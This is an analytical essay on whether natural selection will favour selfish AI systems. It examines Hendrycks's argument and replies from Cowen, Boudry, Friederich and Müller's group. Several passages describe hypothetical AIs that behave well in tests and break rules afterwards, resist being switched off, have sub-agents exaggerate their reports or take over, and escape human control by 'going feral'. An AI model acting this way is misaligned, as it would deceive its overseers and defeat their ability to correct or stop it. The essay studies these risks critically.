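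Hendrycks writes that the equation lets us predict how common a trait will be, but we can do this only if we already know how many copies each variant will leave and how much those copies will differ from the original. The arithmetic is the same whether the trait is honesty or deceit, and we can't use it to determine whether the first row or the second better describes AI.

He also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in population genetics, for the claim that more variation means faster adaptation. Only variation in fitness matters here. In the last row of the table, the three variants differ as much as in the first, but selection has no effect because each leaves two copies.

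### Is "survival of the fittest" circular?

If the fittest are defined as those that survive, "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. Hendrycks answers this objection by saying that fitness measures how well something has propagated and does not cause it to propagate. He would replace the slogan with "propagation of the better-propagated information", and he says that natural selection, rather than fitness, determines an organism's success.

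This is a useful warning against thinking of the fit as strong or good, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. His new slogan is also true by definition, and "natural selection" is the name of the process we are trying to explain. A better answer is that evolutionary explanations make claims about particular traits, and these can be false. In his own example, brown insects outlast red ones because birds are less likely to see them. Watching the birds would test this. The AI equivalent might be that customers keep using models that flatter them, and researchers can test that too.

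Many philosophers also define fitness by the number of offspring we should expect, given an organism's traits, instead of the number it actually has, a view Susan Mills and John Beatty defended in 1979. Suppose two AI models are identical, but one ends up on millions of phones because two executives happen to be friends. That model is fitter by Hendrycks's measure, but by Mills and Beatty's the two are equally fit and one was lucky. Luck matters most in small populations, and since there are only a few leading AI models, a trait could become common among them without having helped any of them spread.

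### Memes, and minds that rebuild ideas

The psychologist Donald Campbell made one of the strongest claims for selection outside biology. He argued that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention", in which people or animals try things without knowing what will work and keep what does. He said this holds even for an engineer's educated guess, because the education itself must have come from earlier blind trials.

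Lewens explains that someone can believe selection happens in culture without sharing Campbell's belief that only selection can produce a good design. Hendrycks's argument requires only the first belief.

Richard Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that culture has a counterpart to the gene, which he called the meme. His examples include tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. Hendrycks gives the example of the 18th-century French tune that English speakers now know as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". People forgot many other tunes of the time, but this one was catchy enough for each generation to pass it on.

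A new copy of a gene comes from a single earlier copy, while someone may come to believe in God after meeting dozens of believers. The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a deeper objection, that people seldom copy ideas, and instead pick up fragments and rebuild the rest from what they already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who tastes a sponge cake and later bakes a similar one. The guest can't have copied the recipe from the taste, and may have remembered one they already knew. Sperber uses the term "attractors" for the forms that people keep arriving at in this way.

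This makes it hard to say which ideas descend from which. Lewens imagines a shy inventor with an excellent gadget that nobody notices and an outgoing one with a poor gadget that everybody sees. People look at the poor gadget, decide they can do better, and end up building something just like the excellent one. If the outgoing inventor is the "parent", his offspring look nothing like him, and if the shy one is, he has many offspring who have never heard of him. Anyone applying the Price equation must first decide which inventor is the parent.

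The same problem arises with AI companies. If two of them release similar assistants, one may have inherited features from the other by copying it, or both may have developed those features independently because they have similar chips, training data and customers.

### Learners who choose

The study of memes never became well established in science. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and later Joseph Henrich did much to develop a more successful line of research on cultural evolution, which starts from how people learn. Learners choose whom to copy, often preferring the successful, the prestigious or the majority, and they may deliberately improve what they learn.

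This research supports Hendrycks's argument in one respect, because it finds that culture can preserve useful methods even if individuals copy badly. Suppose 90 percent of a village uses method A and the rest use B, and each learner has a 10 percent chance of adopting the method they didn't mean to copy. If every learner copies one random person, A falls to 82 percent in the next generation and eventually to 50 percent. If each looks at three people and copies the majority, A settles at about 85 percent. Henrich and Boyd showed in a 1998 model that this conformity can offset copying errors. So a trait could persist across the AI industry even if individual companies imitated each other inaccurately.

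Deliberate improvement is harder to fit into a theory of natural selection. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (2013) argues that minds produce new ideas so non-randomly that Darwinian processes may account for only a small part of cultural evolution. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson reply that selection needs variation that people pass on, but that the variation doesn't have to be random. Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection can act on directed variation, but adds that selection may then explain less.

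Lewens points out that the telephone's design improved without first spreading through a large population. In 1875 Thomas Edison received a translated report on a German device and quickly sketched alternatives, using his own earlier work and an idea from the physicist Helmholtz. New AI models seem to come about in much the same way, since a few expert teams study existing models and try to improve on them. Selection may have more influence on which models become widely used afterwards.

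Lewontin later rejected this use of his ideas. In 1999 he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that evolutionary accounts leave out power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers reply that this criticism applies only to the closest analogies with biology. But the point about power is relevant to AI, because a few executives, investors and officials can change what happens to a whole "population" of models.

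### Are safety-minded companies evolving?

Economists have applied similar ideas to companies. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes in 1982. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen developed a more general theory in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), in which people copy habits and routines, and market competition selects among the firms that use them. They treat Darwin's principles as a framework and say economists still have to find out the details for each industry.

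Hendrycks argues that evolutionary pressure is changing AI companies, and again gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic turning to commercial work. He concedes that this process involves no "actual selection events", since nobody has been eliminated. Safety-minded researchers change their behaviour because of what they expect to happen if they don't. He still calls the process evolution, and says that safety ideas are being selected against.

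If cautious companies were going bankrupt, that would plainly be selection. If companies saw a rival succeed with a hasty release and did the same, we could reasonably call it selection among practices, because one practice would be spreading at the expense of another. But a company that predicts it will lose, and drops its precautions before that happens, is acting on foresight and doesn't need to copy anyone.

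The same distinction appears in the Price equation. Price meant it to cover things that merely persist, such as the apples a shopper keeps. If every company survives and counts as its own single successor, all companies are equally fit and the selection term is zero. Any fall in their average caution then appears in the other term, as in the last row of the table.

The trees in the Rockefeller forest can't agree on a height limit, but companies that can predict losing a race can also predict the disaster that racing might cause. A credible rule could change their plans before it puts anyone out of business. Foresight can also make things worse, because a company may give up precautions for fear of a competitor that doesn't exist yet. Hendrycks's worry is therefore still reasonable, but the game theory earlier in his chapter explains it better than evolution does.

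Selection could still operate in the background. Investors give more money to companies that grow quickly, and those companies can then train more models.

### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will probably meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because he expects many AI agents instead of one dominant system, since profits attract challengers and different jobs suit different designs. He also argues that varied populations are more resilient, as a farm with several crops is less likely to lose its whole harvest. The resilience argument is weak, since variety could be useful without anyone having a reason to provide it. But today's models clearly vary, as the wide range of cooperation rates in Affonso's survey showed.

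For retention, he notes that developers adapt older models, imitate competitors and reuse designs and data. He says the condition requires only some similarity between one generation and the next, but this is too weak. As Godfrey-Smith explains, offspring must resemble their own parents more than other members of the parents' generation. If every new model were equally similar to every old one, because all companies used the same methods and internet text, there would be no differences for selection to preserve.

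Models inherit some differences, since a company that makes small adjustments to an existing model usually keeps most of its behaviour. But other traits change quickly. In Affonso's survey, Google's Flash models started out less cooperative than OpenAI's small models, but the order reversed over successive versions. Two families are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that researchers need to check separately whether each trait persists.

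The third condition, differential fitness, is the easiest to meet, because some models attract more users and imitators than others. Hendrycks suggests that being safe could help a model spread, but that merely seeming safe might also help. A model that people found hard to switch off might also last longer. These guesses about particular traits are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

It is also unclear what should count as a copy. A cheap model might have millions of users but no descendants because its developer abandons the design, while an expensive one with few users might produce the training data for many later models. Lewens describes a similar problem with culture, where theorists measure fitness in several ways that can give different answers.

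AI systems probably meet the conditions, but so do many harmless things. Hendrycks says that video-conferencing software meets them, for example. He recognises that the next question is how intense the selection is, and he expects faster change when only models with certain traits can spread. For each trait, we would also need to compare the strength of selection with how much developers change that trait on purpose. We cannot get those numbers from the three conditions or the Price equation.

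### Machine culture

Other researchers study AI as a carrier of human culture. In "Machine culture" (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, including Henrich, argued that intelligent machines are changing variation, transmission and selection, the three parts of cultural evolution. Machines can produce new variants, such as strategies for games. Chatbots pass on what they have learned from human writing, and recommendation systems influence which songs, articles and opinions become popular.

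*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that recommendation systems change who learns from whom, and that human preferences in turn shape how machines behave. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes the narrower claim that text written by AI is a new source of variation in language, from which people and institutions still select.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a test of whether people can keep what machines discover. Fifteen populations began with eight people, and another 15 began with five people and three machine players. Participants knew that some of the players they learned from might be machines, but not which ones. A machine's discovery could outlast the machine if people could see that it worked better and learn it well enough to teach others. If a strategy were too hard to pass on, people might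 have to keep relying on machines for it.

Ideas can evolve in this way even if the AI systems that carry them stay the same, as the written strategies did in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. The ideas and the systems can also affect each other's evolution, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. A habit could pass from one company's model to another's without anyone copying code or meaning to imitate a rival. It wouldn't have to make a model more useful, as long as it appeared often enough in the text developers collected.

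## The argument that selection will favour selfish AIs

AI systems could evolve and simply become cheaper, or more helpful. In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks argues that the traits most likely to spread are ones that are bad for people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
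3. The mechanisms that lead animals and people to help one another probably won't lead AIs to help people.
4. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.
5. Selfish AIs that were more intelligent than people would erode human control, perhaps catastrophically.

A selfish AI is one that spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense. It makes infected ants climb stalks of grass, where sheep eat the ants and become the fluke's next hosts, but it has no intention of harming the ants.

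Premise 1 is only that selection "may be" dominant, yet the conclusion is that selfish AIs are likely. Suppose you thought premise 1 had a 50 percent chance of being true, and that if it were true, there would be an 80 percent chance of selfish AIs. From this argument, you could then infer only a 40 percent chance of selfish AIs. In his closing section, Hendrycks also argues that strong evolutionary pressure is plausible and so AIs would plausibly become more selfish. This weaker claim follows more easily.

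### How competition could weaken human choice

Hendrycks argues that although people build AIs, competition has been narrowing their choice of which traits to give them for decades. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to follow. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers hadn't planned, including explaining how to make bombs. Developers accepted less understanding and control at each step because the new methods worked better.

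This history shows people giving up a safety property for performance. But Deep Blue was safe largely because it could do nothing except play chess, and the later systems succeeded despite being opaque. So the history is better evidence that people give up safety when it limits performance than that competition favours selfishness.

In the TIME essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then gives it access to bank accounts, and then gives it still more control as companies with tighter restrictions fall behind. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks expects rules to loosen in the same way. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can also break the law, which gives it an advantage as long as the fines are smaller than the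 profits.

Suppose the lawbreaking agents leave 10 percent more copies in each generation and start as 1 percent of the population. They become the majority after 49 generations. That would take about 24 years with a new generation every six months, but only two days with a new one every hour. Hendrycks thinks AIs could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But however quickly an agent's code changes, it may take months to learn whether it makes more money, and selection can't favour the better versions until those results are in.

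Developers can counteract this selection. If they removed the lawbreaking trait from at least one in eleven of the new copies that inherit it, they would cancel the 10 percent advantage and the trait would die out. If lawbreakers left twice as many copies as other agents, developers would have to remove the trait from half. This assumes that all developers make the same effort. If one company does nothing, its agents keep their full advantage. This is why Hendrycks says it won't be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs.

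Someone might object that this is artificial selection, like dog breeding, because people do the choosing. Hendrycks answers that people under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all commercial AI development could count as natural selection. That makes premise 1 much easier to accept but weakens its connection with premise 2. A hospital that picks the most accurate diagnostic model is also responding to competition, and accuracy isn't selfish. The argument needs the narrower claim that competition rewards traits people would reject if they could choose freely.

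### Which harmful traits might spread

Selection might favour AIs that only seem safe. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. An AI could similarly behave well during tests and break rules for profit afterwards. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. But tests wouldn't favour such an AI over an honest one if both passed, so its advantage would have to come from what it did later. It would also need to recognise when someone was testing it.

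Being hard to switch off could also help an AI last. Suppose companies retire 20 percent of their easily removable AIs each year, but only 5 percent of those that run power grids or other vital systems. After ten years, 11 percent of the easily removable AIs and 60 percent of the others would still be running. Engineers could produce this result just by connecting too many things to the AIs, even if the AIs never resisted. In the TIME essay, Hendrycks concludes that people will select against AIs that are easy to turn off. But buyers who foresee this problem may prefer a system they can easily replace, and regulators could require one.

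Hendrycks also worries about dependence on AI, but this need not be dependence on a particular model. A company that can't do its accounts without AI may still be able to change suppliers, in which case its dependence makes it harder to give up AI altogether but doesn't help one model spread more than another. Emotional attachment is more closely tied to a particular AI. In the textbook, Hendrycks suggests that people may resist shutting down an AI that imitates someone they love or pleads for its life.

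His best existing example is probably social media recommendation algorithms. Companies keep and refine the algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the others, so addictive algorithms spread even if many users would rather not have them.

Some harmful traits might spread without being useful. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), researchers replaced bankrupt AI agents with altered versions of profitable ones. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward, because these were linked to other traits that changed at the same time.

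### Why AIs might not extend cooperation to people

In the textbook, Hendrycks imagines a population of foxes that share their food. During a famine, one fox steals from the shared store and feeds only her own cubs. Her cubs survive while others starve, and if they inherit her selfishness, it becomes more common. Sharing can last longer when food is plentiful or the group punishes thieves, so he expects selfishness to spread fastest when few can survive.

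Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms that protect cooperation in nature would mostly help AIs cooperate with each other. Moral reasoning might not protect people either. He notes that people who imagine choosing rules from behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they might be a cow, and AIs might leave humans out in the same way.

The foxes compete for the same food, but different species can often do well together. Reef-building corals shelter algae, which give the corals up to 90 percent of the organic material they produce. Hendrycks discusses this example but doubts that people could offer advanced AIs enough in return. He suggests designing AIs so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well, though he expects AIs to eventually evolve a way around this.

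*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how the two populations might live together. In the model, selection can favour a mix of behaviour that benefits people and behaviour that serves the AI itself.

### Selfish information and selfish behaviour

The textbook's case for premise 2 relies partly on what Hendrycks calls the "information's eye view" of evolution. It extends an idea from Dawkins, who treated organisms as vehicles for their genes. We can picture genes for long beaks competing with genes for short beaks, instead of long-beaked birds competing with short-beaked ones. Hendrycks applies this to all information that evolves, including songs and computer code. The most successful information has many copies and lasts a long time.

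This view can explain some kinds of altruism. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects relatives that share its genes. Some bacteria live in chains of clones in which about one cell in ten kills itself to provide nitrogen for the rest. The bee and the bacterium are altruistic as individuals, but on this view the information they carry is selfish because their sacrifice helps it spread.

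But if even a suicidal bee carries selfish information, then "selfish" means only that the information is good at spreading, and we can infer very little from it about behaviour. Hendrycks says in the textbook that selfish traits aren't the opposite of cooperation. Yet he also predicts a future dominated by selfish AI behaviour, and that prediction requires evidence about which behaviour helps AIs spread.

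The phrase "at the expense of others" makes this gap easy to miss. Whenever one model gains market share, its rivals lose some of theirs. If customers prefer an honest model, it spreads at the expense of dishonest ones, and people benefit. For safety, we need to know whether a model spreads at the expense of people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this narrower definition, in which selfish traits expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. The paper also claims that selfish AIs would have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

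| Example | Good at spreading? | Bad for people? | Bad motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest model that customers prefer | Yes | No | No |
| A model that replaces workers | Yes | For some | Not necessarily |
| An addictive recommendation algorithm | Yes | For many users | No |
| A model that hides hostile aims until it has power | If nobody notices | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks counts the second example as selfish even if the AI doesn't know what a human is. By that standard, the steam drill that raced John Henry in the American folk tale was selfish too. New machines can harm the workers they replace, but we have lived with such machines for centuries without losing control of our future. These machines are weak evidence that AIs will deceive people or seize power.

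Premise 2 is much more convincing if the behaviour that makes an AI popular or profitable also harms people, as with addictive algorithms. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that natural selection promotes selfishness but argues that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes the AIs submissive and prone to flattery.

### Conflict inside a system

The information's-eye view also suggests that parts of an AI system could work against the whole. Children inherit mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes, only from their mothers. A mutation in it can spread by helping daughters even if it harms sons, because sons don't pass it on. Biologists call genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the organism "selfish genetic elements". Similarly, some gut bacteria are harmless until antibiotics kill their competitors, after which they multiply and make their host ill.

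Hendrycks calls this intrasystem goal conflict. He imagines an AI agent that divides a task among sub-agents, which then take over and replace the original goal with their own, as in a coup. The system could fail this way even if people had specified the goal correctly and the main agent had understood it. According to the textbook's online appendix *Intrasystem Conflict Causes*, such a system may not behave as a unified agent.

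The comparison with genes is rather loose. Mitochondrial genes can benefit from harming sons because they leave copies through daughters. A sub-agent that works for ten minutes and then disappears leaves no descendants, so selection can't favour its interests. Hendrycks also mentions that in 2010 one US government agency was promoting cheese while another urged people to eat less saturated fat. This happened because the agencies had conflicting jobs, not because of evolution.

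Selection could matter if the main agent kept the sub-agents that reported the best results and based new ones on them. Sub-agents that exaggerated would then spread unless something checked their reports. This seems a more realistic danger than a coup, at least for now, and engineers could reduce it by measuring results independently. Delegation can also fail in a simpler way. If the task is badly divided, every sub-agent may do its part and the original goal may still not be met.

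### How the argument differs from instrumental convergence

Many older arguments about AI risk depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power and survival. In the usual example, an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible resists being switched off because it could then make no more. This argument can apply to a single AI, provided it can plan. The argument from selection instead requires a population of AIs that spread at different rates, but they don't have to plan.

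The two arguments can also predict different behaviour. Instrumental convergence suggests that an AI will usually protect itself, while selection might favour one that sacrifices itself for its copies. Selection might also favour AIs that give resources to successors that differ slightly from one another, since exact clones could all share a fatal weakness. Hendrycks adds that seeking as much power as possible can reduce fitness. He thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would compete poorly with AIs without the obsession.

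He expects a different kind of convergence, which he calls fitness convergence. If AIs could edit their own values, those that chose to value their own spread above everything else would outcompete the rest. But the two arguments conflict here, because an AI that wants paperclips has a good reason not to change its values. If it did, its future self would care less about making paperclips. Fitness convergence therefore requires some AIs to change their values anyway, perhaps by mistake, before selection can favour them.

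The two arguments would also need different evidence. Researchers might find instrumental power-seeking by testing a single model, but to show selection they would have to find that models with a harmful trait gained users or descendants because of it.

Hendrycks considers his argument more robust because it doesn't depend on a training process going wrong in a particular way. He says it turns AI risk into "a question of degree". He is right that the argument doesn't require an AI obsessed with a single goal, such as making paperclips, but the degree of risk could turn out to be small. The selection and power-seeking arguments can also reinforce each other. Competition might favour AIs that plan well, and those AIs might then seek power because it helps them achieve their goals.

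### Hendrycks's remedies

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks proposes several imperfect safeguards, hoping each will catch some of what the others miss. He starts with AIs' motivations, which are easy to get wrong. In 1908, for example, people in Paris gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and kept rewarding its rescues until they realised it was pushing children in.

He suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid giving an AI one flawed goal. The AI would simulate a debate among delegates for different moral theories, with more delegates for the theories people thought more likely to be true. The outcome would depend heavily on who decided how many delegates each theory got. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with happier digital minds, while Kantian delegates would object to killing humans. They could agree to spare humans and give them good lives.

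His next group of remedies would constrain what AIs do. An artificial conscience is a separate program that examines an agent's possible actions and blocks the immoral ones. Other tools would inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of deception. Training an AI to be honest would help too, but an AI that had deceived itself could honestly say that a dangerous plan was safe. People also deceive themselves, and Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

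These methods could make one company's AI safer, but by his own argument a less careful company would skip them if they were expensive. So a lot depends on his third group, institutions. He wants governments to regulate AI as they do aviation, in addition to the coalition of AIs described earlier. US authorities approve new aircraft designs before they enter service, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over 20 years.

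Aircraft approval can change which designs spread, because a rejected design never reaches customers. Control over computing power could do the same for AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that humans will at first decide which systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow. But regulators can reject a system only for faults they can find. The Volkswagen case shows why they would need to look inside AIs as well as test how they behave.

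Hendrycks also urges companies and countries to cooperate on a scale never seen before to remove the competitive pressure itself. If they succeeded, premise 1 would no longer hold, but they would first have to solve the collective action problem.

His most contentious advice is to avoid giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. He also advises against building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights. Withholding rights is much easier to defend if developers avoid building such AIs. If they built AIs that could suffer, perhaps without realising it, withholding rights could allow a great deal of cruelty.

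## Objections to the argument, and the replies

Hendrycks's main critics accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. They disagree with him about what follows, mostly because people still do so much of the selecting.

### A request for a model

In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper came out, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why it contained no formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that biology and economics have many models Hendrycks could have used, and that Hendrycks was giving a probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen also thought the paper relied too heavily on odd anecdotes, such as the Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine.

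He wanted a model to account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, at least early on. Some buyers might want a ruthless AI, but he doubted that most people want that in an assistant.

Suppose a ruthless sales agent earns its owner 20 percent more per customer than an honest one, but some customers notice and leave. If owners copy whichever agent earns more in total, the ruthless agent spreads only if it drives away fewer than one customer in six, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Whether it spreads therefore depends heavily on whether customers can see what it is doing. It also depends on whom the agent harms, because customers may have no reason to leave if it cheats suppliers instead of them.

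Cowen also wanted a model to include contracts. Economists have long studied how an employer can get good work from someone it can't watch. Suppose hard work raises the value of a project from 60 to 100, but the effort is as bad for the AI as losing 20. On a flat wage, the AI does better by shirking. If it pays its owner a fixed fee and keeps the proceeds, it works hard, because before the fee it gains 80 after accounting for effort, compared with 60 from shirking. An AI that disliked risk would want a safer deal and would shirk more, but Cowen expected it to do a fair amount of work in many cases. If AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them, which would itself be a form of selection.

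Such contracts work only if the AI values what people can offer and can't take the rest. Cowen said people could use them "for some while", and his point is strongest for that early period. Hendrycks is mainly worried about what happens later.

Researchers have since built models of roughly this kind, including *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Such models can show which assumptions lead to disaster, but to get a figure like 80 percent from one, someone would still have to measure how strongly buyers reward each trait.

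### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper for *Philosophical Studies*, object that Hendrycks treats natural selection as either present or absent. They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" where each dimension measures one way a population can resemble a textbook case of evolution.

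The table lists the dimensions that matter most for their argument.

| Dimension | Textbook case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of new variants | Chance | Largely engineers' plans |
| Selection of survivors | Nobody plans it | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

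Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions include how accurately things are copied and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. He also considers whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success, and whether only specialised parts reproduce, as eggs and sperm do in animals. Many real cases are marginal. Empires compete and grow but don't have offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

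Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a textbook case of natural selection. They say, for instance, that selection "loses traction" when companies borrow from each other so freely that lines of descent become tangled. This conclusion seems hasty. As they acknowledge, bacteria often pass genes to one another as well as to their offspring, yet bacteria are notorious for evolving resistance to antibiotics. Borrowing can help a harmful trait spread faster.

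The last row of the table carries most of the weight. A foresighted selector can choose traits that would never survive in the wild.

### Domesticated AI

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

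Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix to his 2023 paper, because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect Lewontin's conditions, but they think it is crucial to whether AIs will be selfish. They accuse him of switching between two meanings of natural selection, using the broad one to show that AIs are subject to it and then expecting the results of blind selection.

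This is a fair criticism of his claim that selection tends to produce selfishness, which he supports mainly with examples from the wild. But it doesn't show that AIs will be safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that breeders produced fighting dogs, and that a military could breed extremely lethal AIs while keeping full control over their reproduction.

Hendrycks replies, in effect, that competing breeders aren't free to choose gentle AIs. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Passengers want to fly safely, so an airline that neglects safety can lose its business. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a popular version of the argument, extends the point to rival states,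 which may want killer robots but have no use for robots that might turn on their makers.

These examples show that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. But airlines and nuclear operators also face strict regulation, and their worst failures are hard to hide. Even so, competition pushed Boeing into the design of the 737 MAX. The examples therefore support Hendrycks's call for regulation about as much as they undermine his pessimism. Rival states might also accept some risk of losing control if they thought a more cautious design would lose them the war.

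Boudry and Friederich consider two ways in which AI differs from aircraft. AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every danger, and engineers understand how it works much less well. Boudry and Friederich reply that having many uses means AI is tested in many ways, and that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. But people find out fairly soon that a potato is poisonous, and a potato cannot behave better during a test, as an AI might.

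### Could a selfish AI fool its breeders?

One reply is that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich say this reply risks being circular, because an AI must already be selfish to want to hide it. For natural selection to have caused the selfishness, AIs would also have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and correcting them. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

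The charge of circularity isn't hard to answer. Training might produce a slightly selfish AI by accident, and selection could then favour it if it passed the tests and earned more money afterwards. An AI could also look safer than it is without intending to, just as a moth can look like a leaf. The objection that selection needs many generations is harder for Hendrycks to answer. The longer the process takes, the more chances developers have to notice it, and a single mistake by an AI may be enough to make them test for the trait from then on.

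### What "going feral" would mean

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, they could become dominant and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. The two philosophers compare this to domestic animals going feral. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory that prints the winners' offspring.

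They add that even then, very intelligent AIs probably wouldn't leave their development to blind evolution. Such AIs could plan their own improvement, so natural selection would matter less as intelligence grew. This is plausible for one dominant AI. If there were many, each might plan well and still have to match its rivals, as AI companies do now, because none of them would control the competition.

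Friederich came to the subject much more worried about AI than Boudry. According to Boudry, writing the paper brought their views closer. Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AIs, though he still fears other disasters. Boudry takes the evolutionary danger more seriously than he did before.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the worry in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They discuss evolvable AI, whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control.

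Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, is cited as an example of an ecosystem. Nobody sets a measure of success for its programs, and parasites, arms races and deception have evolved among them. The programs stay inside a sealed computer environment, so Tierra shows what digital evolution can produce but not that digital evolution has escaped containment.

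Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether that version is better. Its agents also get better at improving agents.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports doubts that breeding would keep AI safe for long. According to the announcement, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control because the traits people wanted, such as more milk, had no bearing on control. Developers want AIs to be more intelligent, and intelligence may help an AI deceive people or escape. On this view, a developer could do everything a careful breeder does and still lose control.

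They also argue that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. An AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually use resources that people need, whatever its goals were. AIs could also evolve faster than organisms, because they can pass on what they have learned and improve their own design instead of relying on chance mutations.

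Attempts to stop such an AI could make it harder to stop, in the same way that antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand is resistant at first, and each clean-up removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only 90 percent of resistant ones. The survivors multiply between clean-ups. Resistant copies then make up about 1 percent of the population after one clean-up, 9 percent after two and half after three.

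For this reason, Müller and his co-authors recommend that people keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over AI reproduction. Such control would be very hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. It would also give whoever held it a great deal of power.

### Boudry's answer

In May 2026 Boudry replied that the distinction between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios is much the same as his own between domestication and going feral, and that today's AI is still firmly on the domesticated side. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents produce successors, and that the agents don't reproduce in the wild. Quillette also published a version of the essay as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

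He rejects the idea that greater intelligence brings a desire to escape, pointing out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and are as easy to control as ever. The example does show that skill and ambition are separate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it could hardly become difficult to control. Coding agents with internet access would be a better test.

Müller and his colleagues objected that nobody controls AI development as a whole. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for the versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may select for those that get past security. Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and breeders with different tastes produced many different kinds of dogs. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that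 all AIs will become selfish in the same way.

Whether breeding AIs makes them safe depends on what the breeders have in common. Dog breeders had no shared reason to want aggressive dogs, whereas most companies want profit and most platforms want attention. Boudry accepts that AIs bred for such purposes could harm people, as cigarettes do, but he blames human intentions instead of blind evolution. Someone addicted to an app may not care about the difference, but it matters for predictions. A company that breeds an addictive AI can usually switch it off, while an AI that had evolved to survive might prevent the company from doing so.

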